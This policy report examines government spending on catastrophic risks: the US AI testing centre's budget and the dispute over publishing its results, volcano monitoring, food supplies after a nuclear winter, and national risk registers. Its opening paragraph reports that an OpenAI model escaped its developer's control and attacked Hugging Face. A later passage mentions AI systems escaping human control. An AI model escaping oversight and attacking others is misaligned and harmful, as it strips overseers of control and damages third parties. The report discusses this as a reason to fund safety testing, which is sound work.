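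In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. At a hearing the next day, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more resources. Obernolte cited the attack as a reason to act urgently and said the centre would probably need close to $100 million a year. He had proposed the same sum a month earlier, so the attack strengthened an existing argument. The final FY2027 appropriation will show whether it also increased the centre's funding.

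### The June order and the dispute over publication

The White House responded to the new models faster than Congress did, mainly by giving the work to other agencies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The three also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the results with AI developers and researchers.

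A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd referred to reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results (Budd, 2026). Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the centre keep working and, as far as possible, publish. He cited the centre's studies of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which found serious security weaknesses in its models that American businesses could then avoid.

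The government has good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, and a list of the weaknesses that testers found in an American model could help a foreign government exploit them. But outside researchers cannot check a secret test, and companies cannot learn from each other's failures if the government keeps the results to itself. Under the June order, unlike in Britain, even the company that made a model may have to wait for the NSA's permission to see the results.

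The dispute also complicates the budget request. NIST proposed to judge the centre's expansion by the number of evaluations it publishes: eight in FY2027 with the increase and four without it, then twelve a year instead of five from FY2029. The increase works out at about $4 million per extra report in the first year and just over $2 million later, although it would also pay for other work. If the centre is not allowed to publish, it will fail this measure even if its testing is good.

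### Testing and research in other agencies

The new order makes the centre's budget a less complete measure of US spending on AI testing. The NSA, which keeps its budget secret, has had an AI Security Center since 2023. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories have tested whether models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge, which Commerce Department staff could hardly do alone. IFP expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to keep doing some of the testing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

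A mandate doesn't guarantee that an agency can do the job. IFP found that CISA, which is responsible for defending American infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release. The White House had to set up a task force in a hurry, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting.

Federal grants for AI safety research are funded separately, and no budget line gives their total. The clearest example is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science. Its first awards, in 2023, came to $10.9 million for research on AI systems that keep working safely in unfamiliar conditions. Some of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, rather than the government. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on systems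 that resist deliberate deception. Such research can help against catastrophic failures, but much of it deals with ordinary ones, such as a vehicle that misreads a road sign.

The White House requested $4.0 billion for the NSF in FY2027, less than half of the $8.75 billion the agency received for FY2026. It promised to concentrate on AI and quantum research. The House committee would provide $7 billion and the Senate committee $8.8 billion. More AI research would not necessarily mean more safety research, since a grant for a faster model also counts as AI research.

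### How large the gap is

The centre's appropriation is one hundredth of the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's package allows for AI safety and governance. That gap is large enough to support the claim that governments underfund protection, but the $1 billion covers more than a testing centre, so a fair comparison has to include other programmes.

| What is counted | $ million a year | Share of the benchmark | Per American |
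|---|---|---|---|
| The centre's appropriation, FY2026 | 10 | 1% | 3 cents |
| The same with the loan | 15 | 1.5% | 4 cents |
| The centre as requested for FY2027 | 27 | 2.7% | 8 cents |
| All of NIST's AI work, FY2026 | 56 | 5.6% | 16 cents |

NIST's whole AI programme, the loan and a generous guess of $50 million for research grants add up to about $110 million, a ninth of the benchmark. Secret spending would have to provide another $390 million a year to reach half the benchmark, the point at which the claim would fail. That is possible, since American intelligence agencies spend tens of billions, but there is no public sign of it.

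Even before the October 2026 increase, the budget of Britain's institute was worth about $1.15 per person, roughly 40 times the American appropriation per person. Canada spends about six times as much per person as the United States. IFP says the United States would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's share of government spending, but that figure looks too high. Britain's £66 million for 2025/26 was about 0.005 per cent of its public spending, and the same share of American federal spending is about $350 million.

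Comparisons per head also exaggerate the difference in what the two countries can do. A good test for biological weapons advice costs about the same to design in a country of 70 million people as in one of 340 million. In total, Britain planned to spend five to eight times as much as the American centre, depending on whether the loan counts. The low American figure is still odd, because the United States has more lives to protect and nearly all the leading companies, so it has at least as much reason as any other country to pay for such tests without waiting for others.

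### The case for a small budget

AI companies already pay for a lot of testing. They have the models, the computers and the best-paid specialists, and they need to know what their products can do. IFP accepts that industry is good at measuring general abilities, and assigns few staff to that work even in its $84 million plan. A government centre can concentrate on work that companies do badly or can't do, such as tests that use classified knowledge of weapons, checks on Chinese models and independent confirmation of a company's own results. Independent confirmation requires enough staff to disagree with the company, and a centre that relies on the company for most of its evidence may not have them.

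The centre might also struggle to spend much more money well. Kratsios told the House committee that experts in AI testing can easily earn more in the private sector. NIST plans to pay most of its new scientists $144,000 or $169,000 a year. H.R. 9363 would cap the number of specially recruited technical experts, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. Without higher pay or more freedom to hire, part of a sudden funding increase would probably go to contractors.

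These arguments support gradual growth more than staying at $10 million. According to IFP, the Commerce Department could begin expanding the centre without Congress, because about 70 per cent of NIST's roughly $1.1 billion laboratory account is flexible. Moving $69 million, about 9 per cent of the flexible money, would raise the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million. The "up to $10 million" in the FY2026 statement is an obstacle, and other laboratories would lose the money the centre gained, but the small budget reflects the administration's priorities as well as those of Congress.

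Someone who thinks the danger is remote could still support the larger budget. On the cautious values in Shulman and Thornley's test, an $84 million centre would pay for itself if it lowered the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 770,000. That is less than 3 per cent of the AI risk, even on Fodor's low estimate. It is less clear whether testing alone removes any risk, because CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model that fails. The benefit depends on whether the company, or another part of the government, acts on the result.

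## Risks that no agency owns

NASA has an office for asteroids, several American agencies prepare for epidemics, and Britain has an institute for AI. But no agency is responsible for the worldwide effects of a very large volcanic eruption, or for feeding people if an eruption or a nuclear war dimmed the sun and ruined several harvests. The arguments for spending on these risks are much the same as for the others, so comparing the two groups helps show whether governments respond to the size of a risk or to something else.

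### Eruptions large enough to cool the world

Volcanologists measure an eruption's magnitude by the mass of material it throws out, and each step up the scale means ten times as much. The last eruption of magnitude 7 was Tambora, in present-day Indonesia, in 1815. It killed tens of thousands of people nearby, and its sulphur cooled the world enough that snow fell in New England in June 1816 and harvests failed in western Europe. Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes covers eruptions of magnitude 8 or more, which happen perhaps once every 15,000 years.

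Researchers can count past large eruptions by the layers of sulphur they left in polar ice. The ice cores imply a one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years, according to the University of Cambridge. That is about 0.18 per cent a year, some 20,000 times the chance of an impact by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across. The eruption would probably kill far fewer people than the impact.

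The undersea eruption near Tonga in January 2022 produced the biggest atmospheric explosion ever recorded by instruments. It lasted only 11 hours and killed four people, and scientists regard it as a near miss, according to Eos' *People Need to Think Bigger About Volcanic Catastrophes*. It released little sulphur, so it did not cool the climate as Tambora had.

### Volcano monitoring and the 2019 law

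The US Geological Survey runs five observatories that monitor the country's roughly 170 potentially active volcanoes. Seismometers detect rock breaking as magma rises, GPS receivers measure the ground swelling, and other instruments sample volcanic gas. In 1991 American and Philippine scientists used such signs to forecast the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, and the evacuation saved at least 5,000 lives.

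Congress gave the USGS $37.5 million for volcano hazards in both FY2025 and FY2026, according to the Department of the Interior (2026), while the programme's staff fell from 155 to 146. Congress gave $94.9 million in FY2026 for work on earthquakes, which threaten many more American homes.

A 2019 law created a national early-warning system to monitor each volcano as closely as its threat deserves. It authorized $55 million over five years, matching the USGS's estimate of the system's cost. The annual appropriations never reached that sum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2025), and the USGS warned that some or all of 34 threatening volcanoes might remain under-monitored. According to the House Committee on Natural Resources' *House Report 119-291* (2025), Congress provided $2.2 million for the system in FY2022, a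 fifth of the $11 million a year that the law allowed. The law also called for research grants and a watch office staffed day and night, but the system's advisory committee, NVEWSAC, says Congress has funded neither.

Congress provided more money after a disaster. In 2018 an eruption of Kīlauea, in Hawaii, destroyed hundreds of homes and damaged the volcano's observatory. The following year Congress provided $73.4 million to repair the monitoring network and build new facilities, more than the law had authorized for the whole early-warning system. Emergency funding for epidemics has similarly exceeded regular budgets.

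The authorization lapsed after FY2023. In December 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed *H.R. 3176* (2025), which would renew it with the same $55 million for FY2026 to FY2029. A Senate bill would authorize $75 million over a longer period.

For FY2027 the White House requested $29.5 million for volcano hazards, a cut of 21 per cent, and wants the programme to prioritise geothermal energy and critical minerals around volcanoes. The House committee's bill would provide $186.0 million for all natural hazards, against a request of $136.5 million, according to Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026), but it fully protects only the earthquake programme. After earthquakes and landslides, about $77.5 million remains for volcanoes and three other programmes, down from $90.7 million in FY2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November, and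 neither bill is law. Both chambers' stopgap bills kept the Interior Department's agencies at FY2026 levels, with a few exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026).

Even full funding of the early-warning system would do little to reduce the global risk, because the system covers only American volcanoes. The next magnitude 7 eruption could easily come from an unmonitored volcano in Indonesia or the Andes. The USGS has a programme that helps other countries in a volcanic crisis, but it is small.

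### The comparison with asteroids

In August 2022, a month before DART hit its asteroid, the volcanologists Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani argued in a *Nature* comment, *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022), that a large eruption is hundreds of times more likely over the next century than asteroid and comet impacts combined. Asteroid defence had several agencies and hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but there was no coordinated action or large-scale investment for eruptions. They repeated this complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*.

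The gap has widened since. NASA's planetary defence budget more than doubled between FY2023 and FY2026. The volcano programme's budget rose from $33.3 million in FY2022 to $37.5 million, but inflation has offset nearly all of that increase.

One objection is that a spacecraft can push an asteroid aside, while nobody can stop an eruption. Mani's answer, quoted by the University of Birmingham, was that deflecting asteroids had also seemed inconceivable until NASA set up an office for it in 2016, though the physics of deflection was never in doubt. Geothermal drillers have pierced magma several times without much damage, but drilling into a pocket of magma is far from relieving the pressure in a chamber that holds a hundred cubic kilometres of it.

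The case for volcano spending is stronger if it rests on warning and preparation. Suppose a magnitude 7 eruption cost the United States $1 trillion, a sixteenth of the estimated cost of COVID-19. The expected loss would be $1.8 billion a year, and the whole volcano budget would pay for itself by preventing 2 per cent of that loss. Early warning could prevent some of the loss by keeping aircraft out of the ash and giving governments time to buy food, but it could not prevent the cooling, which would cause much of the damage.

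### Harvests without sunlight

An eruption cools the climate by releasing sulphur dioxide, which forms fine droplets of sulphuric acid high in the atmosphere. The droplets reflect sunlight and mostly fall out within two or three years. Burning cities would instead produce soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. The warmed air would carry the soot above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, so it could stay up for most of a decade.

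Cold would harm crops more than darkness would. In Canada or Ukraine, a slightly cooler summer can bring the first frost before the grain ripens, and the farmer loses the whole crop. Rainfall would also decline, because less water would evaporate from cooler seas.

In 2022, a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, published the most cited estimate of famine after a nuclear war. In the mildest case, a war between India and Pakistan puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and about 250 million people lack food by the end of the second year. In the worst case, a war between the United States and Russia produces 150 million tonnes, and more than 5 billion people starve. Both figures assume that countries stop trading food and farmers don't switch crops.

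#### How long the stocks would last

The world holds about 900 million tonnes of grain at the end of a season. A person can survive on roughly 600 grams a day, so 8.2 billion people eating nothing else would need 1.8 billion tonnes a year. The stocks would last six months if everyone stopped feeding grain to animals and shared it perfectly. China has about half of the stocks, though, and exporting countries tend to restrict sales when prices rise, as several did in 2008.

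The stocks might be enough after an eruption like Tambora. If the world lost a tenth of its grain harvest two years running, the shortfall would be under 600 million tonnes. Poor importing countries could still go hungry, because the grain would be in the wrong places and cost too much. Six months of food would run out long before harvests recovered from a large nuclear war.

Some governments keep grain reserves, but these are meant for a war or a disruption in trade. Finland stores at least six months of grain for its people, and Norway began rebuilding its stocks in 2024 and aims to hold three months' supply by 2029. The United States sold the last grain in its main emergency reserve in 2008 and now holds cash for food aid, which would buy little in a worldwide shortage.

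No government has a funded programme for feeding its people through years of poor sunlight. Much of the research comes from one small charity, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies hardier crops, seaweed and ways of turning wood into sugar. Finland has supported a company that grows protein without sunlight, from hydrogen and carbon dioxide, but did so to build an industry.

#### The dispute over nuclear winter

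Scientists disagree about whether a nuclear war would produce nearly as much soot as Xia's team assumed. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires in a war between India and Pakistan. They found that little soot would rise high enough to last and that the war would barely affect the climate. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, objected that the simulation used a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. A team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, then found that the outcome depends heavily on the amount of fuel and how high the smoke rises.

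The estimates differ so much because they multiply four uncertain numbers: how many cities burn, how much fuel each contains, what share of the fuel turns to soot, and what share of the soot reaches the upper atmosphere. If each number is half of what the pessimists assume, the soot falls to a sixteenth, from 150 million tonnes to about 9 million. That much soot would still threaten hundreds of millions of people, according to Xia's figures.

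Governments have funded some research on the question. Congress ordered a review from the National Academies, which advise it on science. In their 2025 report, the Academies found large uncertainties at every step and called for more research. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, due to report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The dispute over nuclear war's effects on the climate only partly weakens the case for preparing food supplies, because large volcanic eruptions are known to cool the climate.

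### A law to cover every catastrophe

In the United States, the Agriculture Department deals with threats to crops, the Pentagon with nuclear war and the USGS with volcanoes. Two senators, the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters, proposed a bill to address such dangers together. According to an article supporting the bill in Breaking Defense (2022), each agency worked with its own priorities and resources, and nobody had ever assessed the dangers as a whole.

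Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence law. It covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, sudden climate change and new technologies. The act defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of anything that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide (quoted in Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*).

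The Act mainly required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to do two things. They had to coordinate an assessment of the risks over the next 30 years, due within a year and then every ten years. They also had to add to federal disaster plans a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, which is the closest thing in American law to a plan for feeding people without harvests, and then test it in an exercise.

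The department commissioned the assessment from the research institute RAND (2024), which found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The assessment came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. There is no public sign of the civilian strategy or the exercise.

Little money followed, either. The Act assigned responsibility for describing the risks but not for reducing them. It has no budget line of its own and gave Homeland Security no power over what other departments spend. The volcano programme's budget was the same in the two fiscal years after the assessment appeared, and the White House then proposed to cut it.

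The Act was still in force in 2026, but its next assessment isn't due until about 2033. Portman left the Senate soon after the Act passed, and Peters did not run again in 2026. In March 2025 President Trump signed an order moving more responsibility for disaster preparation to states and local governments. A single state can do little about a famine across the northern hemisphere, though this approach may work for floods.

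### What national risk registers leave out

Britain has been trying to list its dangers for longer. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a government assessment that covers risks from floods to cyberattacks. Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge researchers, call the country a world leader in such assessments. But when Boyd and Wilson (2021) examined the register in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, it included nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, and mentioned AI once, in passing.

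The register's method makes such gaps likely. Officials estimate the chance of most hazards occurring within five years, and of deliberate attacks within two. For years the register's chart began at a probability of 1 in 20,000 over five years, which excluded anything less likely than about 1 in 1,000 a century. The chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid, at 1 in 120,000 a century, is far below that cutoff. More recent editions group everything under 0.2 per cent in the lowest band, so they give a 1 in 600 risk the same rating as a 1 in a million risk.

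The harm scale has a similar limit. Its top band starts at 1,000 British deaths, so a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country would get the same score as a flood that killed 1,001. A minister who ranked risks by these scores would have no reason to put the worst ones first.

Some risks are left out of the register for reasons other than rarity. A magnitude 7 eruption somewhere in the world has about a 0.9 per cent chance of happening in any five-year period, well above the register's lowest likelihood band. But the register's volcanic scenario covers ash and gas drifting over from Iceland. An eruption in Indonesia would affect Britain by causing a food shortage, which a different department handles.

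New Zealand's register was even harder to judge in 2021, because the government kept it secret. It reportedly had 42 entries and considered the "maximum credible" version of each threat, which should capture worse disasters than Britain's "reasonable worst case". But the government's published disaster strategy focused on natural hazards such as earthquakes and did not mention global catastrophes. Secrecy can hide a country's weak points from an enemy, but it also prevents outside scientists from noticing what officials have left out. Officials had made such an omission in New Zealand's pandemic plans, which considered influenza but not coronaviruses.

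Boyd and Wilson suggest assessing the risk of a harmful condition, such as blocked sunlight, from all its causes together. This could change the ranking considerably. Adding Ord's estimate of a 5 per cent chance per century of a full-scale nuclear war to the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption gives about 1.2 per cent over five years. In Britain's register, that would fall in the middle band for likelihood and probably the top band for harm. Not every such war or eruption would cause a famine, but officials would at least have to ask how Britain, which imports about 40 per cent of its food, would cope.

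Boyd and Wilson also want an independent body to compare extreme risks and answer to the public for how well the country prepares. They doubt that a department busy with daily work can do this, since each department thinks its own risks are important. A new body could publish better rankings, but the American Act suggests that it would also need some influence over budgets.

### If scale decided the budget

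Shulman and Thornley's cautious values allow a rough comparison of each danger's expected cost to the United States. The nuclear famine estimate in the table combines Ord's probability of a full-scale war with an assumed one-in-ten chance that such a war would starve five in nine Americans to death, the same death rate used for a supervolcanic eruption. The asteroid estimate is based on the assumption that an impact would kill a quarter of Americans.

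| Danger | Value of removing it, per year | US spending, FY2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Famine after a nuclear war | about $64 billion | close to nothing |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about $1.3 billion | $37.5 million, mostly for local hazards |
| Asteroid over a kilometre wide | about $50 million | about $338 million, mostly to find smaller ones |

Asteroids get the most money, volcanoes less and food the least, which is the reverse of the order we would see if scale alone drove spending. The figure for food could easily be ten times too high, since the chances of war and of famine are both guesses and bombs would kill many Americans before famine could, but food would still rank first by scale.

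Tractability explains part of this, because the asteroid search was a cheap way to remove most of a risk, while no amount of money would remove the risk of an eruption. It explains much less about funding to prepare for food shortages. A programme of $100 million a year for seed stores, rationing plans and trials of hardy crops would break even if it prevented about one in 640 of the expected deaths from nuclear famine, and the same work would help after an eruption.

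The lack of an owner can't be the whole explanation either. The USGS has run a volcano programme since 1980, but its budget has barely kept up with inflation in recent years. NASA's spending on asteroids had already risen more than tenfold before it opened its planetary defence office in 2016.

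## What explains which risks get funded

The table compares the seven programmes. Its risk column gives Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over a century, except for the famine, where it gives the rough chance of a nuclear war that starves most Americans. The benchmark for disease, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI is the cost of a list of measures. For asteroids and volcanoes, it is the value to Americans of preventing the worst events, which is the most it would make sense to spend against them.

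| Programme | Spending a year | Rough benchmark | Estimated risk | Level | Timing | Composition | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, US | about $338 million | $50 million for large ones | 1 in 1 million | Adequate now, far too low in 1998 | Jumps, mostly without an impact | Global threats first | Lasted |
| Biodefence, US | up to $6.7 billion | $30 billion | 1 in 30 | About a fifth | Follows attacks and outbreaks | Mostly known agents | Mostly lasted; local grants shrank |
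| Biological Weapons Convention | about $3 million | $80 million | 1 in 30 | About 4% | No rise after 2001 | Far less than national programmes | Small but steady |
| AI testing, Britain | about $80 million, plus a share of £120 million | $40 million | 1 in 10 | Above a weak benchmark | Followed warnings and near misses | 2026 package mostly for misuse and disease | Lasted so far |
| AI testing, US | $10 million | $1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1%, or a ninth on the widest count | No response yet | Cyberattack, weapons, foreign models | Flat since FY2024 |
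| Volcanoes, US | $37.5 million | up to $1.3 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Probably low | Jumped after Kīlauea | Local hazards | Barely kept up with prices |
| Food without sunlight, US | close to nothing | $100 million to begin | 1 in 200 | Far too low | No jump | No programme | No programme |

### The size of the risk

Governments respond to the size of a risk within a single field, but this pattern does not hold between fields. Congress told NASA to look for kilometre-wide asteroids before it asked for smaller ones. Yet per unit of risk, using Ord's estimates, the United States spends about 300,000 times as much on asteroids as on AI, even if the AI total includes all of the roughly $110 million for testing, standards and research grants.

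Part of that gap is reasonable, because most asteroid money now goes to regional threats, and finding asteroids is far more tractable than making AI safe. Critics dispute Ord's AI estimate, but even with Fodor's much lower figure, the ratio is about 1,500.

### Free riding and the kind of help a risk needs

The economist Scott Barrett refined the free-riding argument by asking how many countries have to act. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, explains that one capable country can provide some global public goods alone, such as a system for deflecting an asteroid. Eradicating polio requires every country, because the virus survives wherever the effort is weakest. Slowing climate change depends on the combined effort of many countries, but not all. A summary of Barrett's scheme by the research project AI Impacts (2016) also includes goods that countries provide by refraining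 from an action, such as nuclear non-proliferation.

These distinctions fit much of the record. One country can search for asteroids on everyone's behalf, and for years only the United States did. The blog post *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) quotes a National Academy of Sciences report that it was then the only country with an active, government-sponsored search. One country can also test an AI model for everyone. Volcano monitoring is more like polio eradication, because a better American network does not make up for an unmonitored volcano in Indonesia. The Biological Weapons Convention depends on restraint, and governments can't secure much of it by hiring more staff in Geneva.

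Anomaly warns that free riding can leave a good underfunded even when one country could provide it alone. But in 2009 no other country was close to running an asteroid survey, so waiting for another country to do it would have been a poor strategy for the United States.

Free riding works best as an explanation of the Pandemic Fund's shortfall, since donors shared the fund's aims but gave much less than it needed. It doesn't explain why governments have neglected emergency food. Research on hardier crops is a global public good, but grain reserves, seed stores and rationing plans mostly benefit the country that pays for them. Norway's grain, for example, feeds Norwegians, and a country that stores none can't count on getting another country's. If free riding were the main obstacle, governments should find these national measures the easiest protections to fund, yet none has a programme for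 years of failed harvests.

### What voters reward

Recent, visible events explain American biodefence funding well, since every large increase followed an attack or an outbreak. They explain asteroid funding less well, because the White House had decided on a larger search budget before the Chelyabinsk meteor of 2013, after which Green, in *Planetary Defense*, describes an unprecedented rise in political will.

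Events also don't explain why the money so often goes to response rather than preparation. The best evidence comes from ordinary disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, which is mostly payments to people such as farmers who have lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection, firefighter training and hurricane planning. Its model compares each county with itself in other election years and adjusts for nationwide swings, so a county that always votes Republican or floods every spring doesn't distort the result.

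When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness over two election cycles cost $6.7 million and cut damage in the following cycle by about 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.40 within one cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated that it saved about $15 when later cycles were included, assuming an interest rate of 4 per cent and that protections such as flood walls lose 6 per cent of their value each year.

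Given the margin of error on the 0.105 per cent, the saving could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even a saving of $3 would make preparedness a good investment.

Healy and Malhotra then looked for the reason. Relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters did not simply forget. Very large preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones. Voters rewarded only money that went directly to individuals, not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study can't show whether people undervalue prevention or just prefer direct payments.

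Politicians acted in line with these incentives. For every dollar of relief, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. Most of the 5 cents went to firefighting grants connected with terrorism.

Some disasters create demand for prevention. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government spent heavily on airport security, which passengers can see. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved a measure that included $4.1 billion for flood control. It passed easily even in Los Angeles, which most of the spending would not directly protect.

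The demand may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The polls asked different questions, which exaggerates the fall, but the fall is too large for wording alone to explain.

Living through a disaster is not enough to persuade people to support preparedness spending. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that attributed opposition to poor information about what preparedness achieves compared with relief, rather than to a lack of disaster experience. This may partly explain why COVID-19 did not lead Congress to fund Biden's pandemic plan.

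#### Disasters that nobody can learn from

Floods and hurricanes recur, so voters at least have a chance to learn from them. The legal scholar Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the rarest catastrophes are different. People who overuse a shared pasture can see the grass thinning and agree to keep fewer animals, but nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once, to everyone.

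Wiener names three causes of neglect. The first is that people overlook a danger if no example comes to mind, which Ord also argues. The second is mass numbing, in which concern does not grow in step with the number of victims, so 5 billion deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than 5 million. The third is underdeterrence. A minister or company director normally fears voters or courts, but that fear is weaker if the disaster would destroy the institutions that could punish them.

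All this fits emergency food and supervolcanoes. It fits asteroids badly, because Congress ordered a search even though nobody has seen a kilometre-wide asteroid hit the Earth. Experts may have succeeded there partly because NASA could run the search on $4 million a year. Wiener finds that experts worry more than the public about risks of this kind, so it matters how much they can get done before the public shares their concern.

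### An agency, a project and a contractor

Interviews suggest why some funding requests do better than others. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and campaign groups. One said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for preparedness, the treasury asks what preparedness means and what the return will be. There is no standard definition that would satisfy a budget official.

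A clear price and schedule only partly explain which projects get funded. Budget officials can assess a project more easily when it has a price and a launch date, which helps to explain why Congress paid for NEO Surveyor and DART. But the early-warning system for American volcanoes also had a price, and Congress never funded it in full. British ministers have kept paying for the country's AI institute, even though it has no end date.

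The same official told Nathan and Hyams that once a policy area has resources and some coherence, it becomes harder to cut. Asteroid defence and the main biodefence programmes have kept most of their gains. An existing budget line is therefore a fair explanation of why funding survives, but a poor one of why it grows, since the American volcano programme has long had a budget line and Britain built its AI institute from nothing. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and those people's own contacts, so the interviews are better for suggesting explanations than for showing how common those explanations are.

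Industrial interests explain some of the largest sums. Drug manufacturers want contracts for the national stockpile, and a laboratory with a gap in its schedule probably helped DART get funded. This kind of support depends on whether a company profits from the protection. AI has the richest companies, but they don't sell tests to the government, and a stronger testing centre might delay their products. The wealth of an industry that creates a danger may even make protection against it harder to fund.

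### The national security label

Defence budgets are large, which gives officials a good reason to call a risk a security problem. The Senate's defence bill for FY2027 would provide nearly $1.1 trillion, including $35.6 billion for air and missile defence, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That last amount would exceed the $30 billion benchmark for American pandemic defence.

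Fear of terrorism increased funding for biodefence after 2001, and both AI testing bodies now present their work as a matter of security. But a link to security doesn't guarantee funding. The Biological Weapons Convention gets very little money, even though it deals with a plainly military danger, because governments also treat their own secrets and freedom of action as part of their security. Nor is such a link always necessary, since asteroid defence grew inside a civilian space agency.

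Labelling a risk a security threat to all of humanity has worked even less well. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that every attempt to establish nuclear weapons or climate change as such a threat has failed so far. The national security label works better, but it favours spending on defence against enemies. An AI testing body can therefore more easily justify work on Chinese models and cyberattacks than on systems that escape human control.

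None of the seven explanations fits every case in the table. A combination of them fits somewhat better: governments fund work to reduce a catastrophic risk when it also serves something they already want. Asteroid searches supported plans for human spaceflight, biodefence addressed the threat of terrorism, and the British institute gave its government a leading role in AI. Preparing to feed people after a nuclear war has no comparable use, and a minister who proposed it would have to discuss years of losing most of the harvest. However, this explanation is also the easiest to fit after the fact, because almost any funded programme has some other benefit.

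### Rules that protect without a budget

A small government budget may understate how much is spent on reducing a risk if the government makes others pay for it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers bear most of the cost of protection, while the AI Office needs only enough staff to check their work. If 20 developers each spent €10 million a year on compliance, their safety work would total €200 million, more than four times the office's initial budget of €46 million. That spending would not appear in any public account.

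The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer by restricting the gases that destroy it, shows how much governments can achieve this way, though comparing budgets would have missed most of its success. Barrett stresses that once enough countries had joined, the treaty imposed trade sanctions on those that had not. Anomaly adds that the gases had cheap and effective substitutes.

The strength of the objection depends on the danger. It hardly affects the verdicts on asteroids and volcanoes, because nobody can regulate them. It matters more for engineered pathogens, because there are rules on risky research and DNA orders. For AI, it could overturn a verdict based on money alone. If the European office uses its powers well, Europe may be doing more than Britain on a similar budget.

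It doesn't excuse the US federal government's record. Congress has given the American centre little money and no power to make companies hand over a model. Regulation also needs some public spending to work, because someone has to check what companies report.

### What the companies spend

AI developers also pay to test their own models, but few publish what they spend, so nobody can reliably add their safety work to the public total.

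Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or about $84 million an hour. The British institute's £60 million and the American centre's $10 million come to about $90 million a year, which the four companies would spend in little more than an hour at that rate.

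Nothing suggests that the two sums in this ratio should be equal. The companies are buying data centres and other equipment, including warehouses and computers that have nothing to do with advanced AI. Testing mostly requires skilled people, who are expensive but cost far less than data centres. The comparison is still relevant to Leigh's worry that capability may grow faster than the defences against it.

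Governments also fund AI capability. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in the scientific research it supports (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). That is 500 times the testing centre's annual appropriation, so a general shortage of public money for AI can't explain why the centre is so small.

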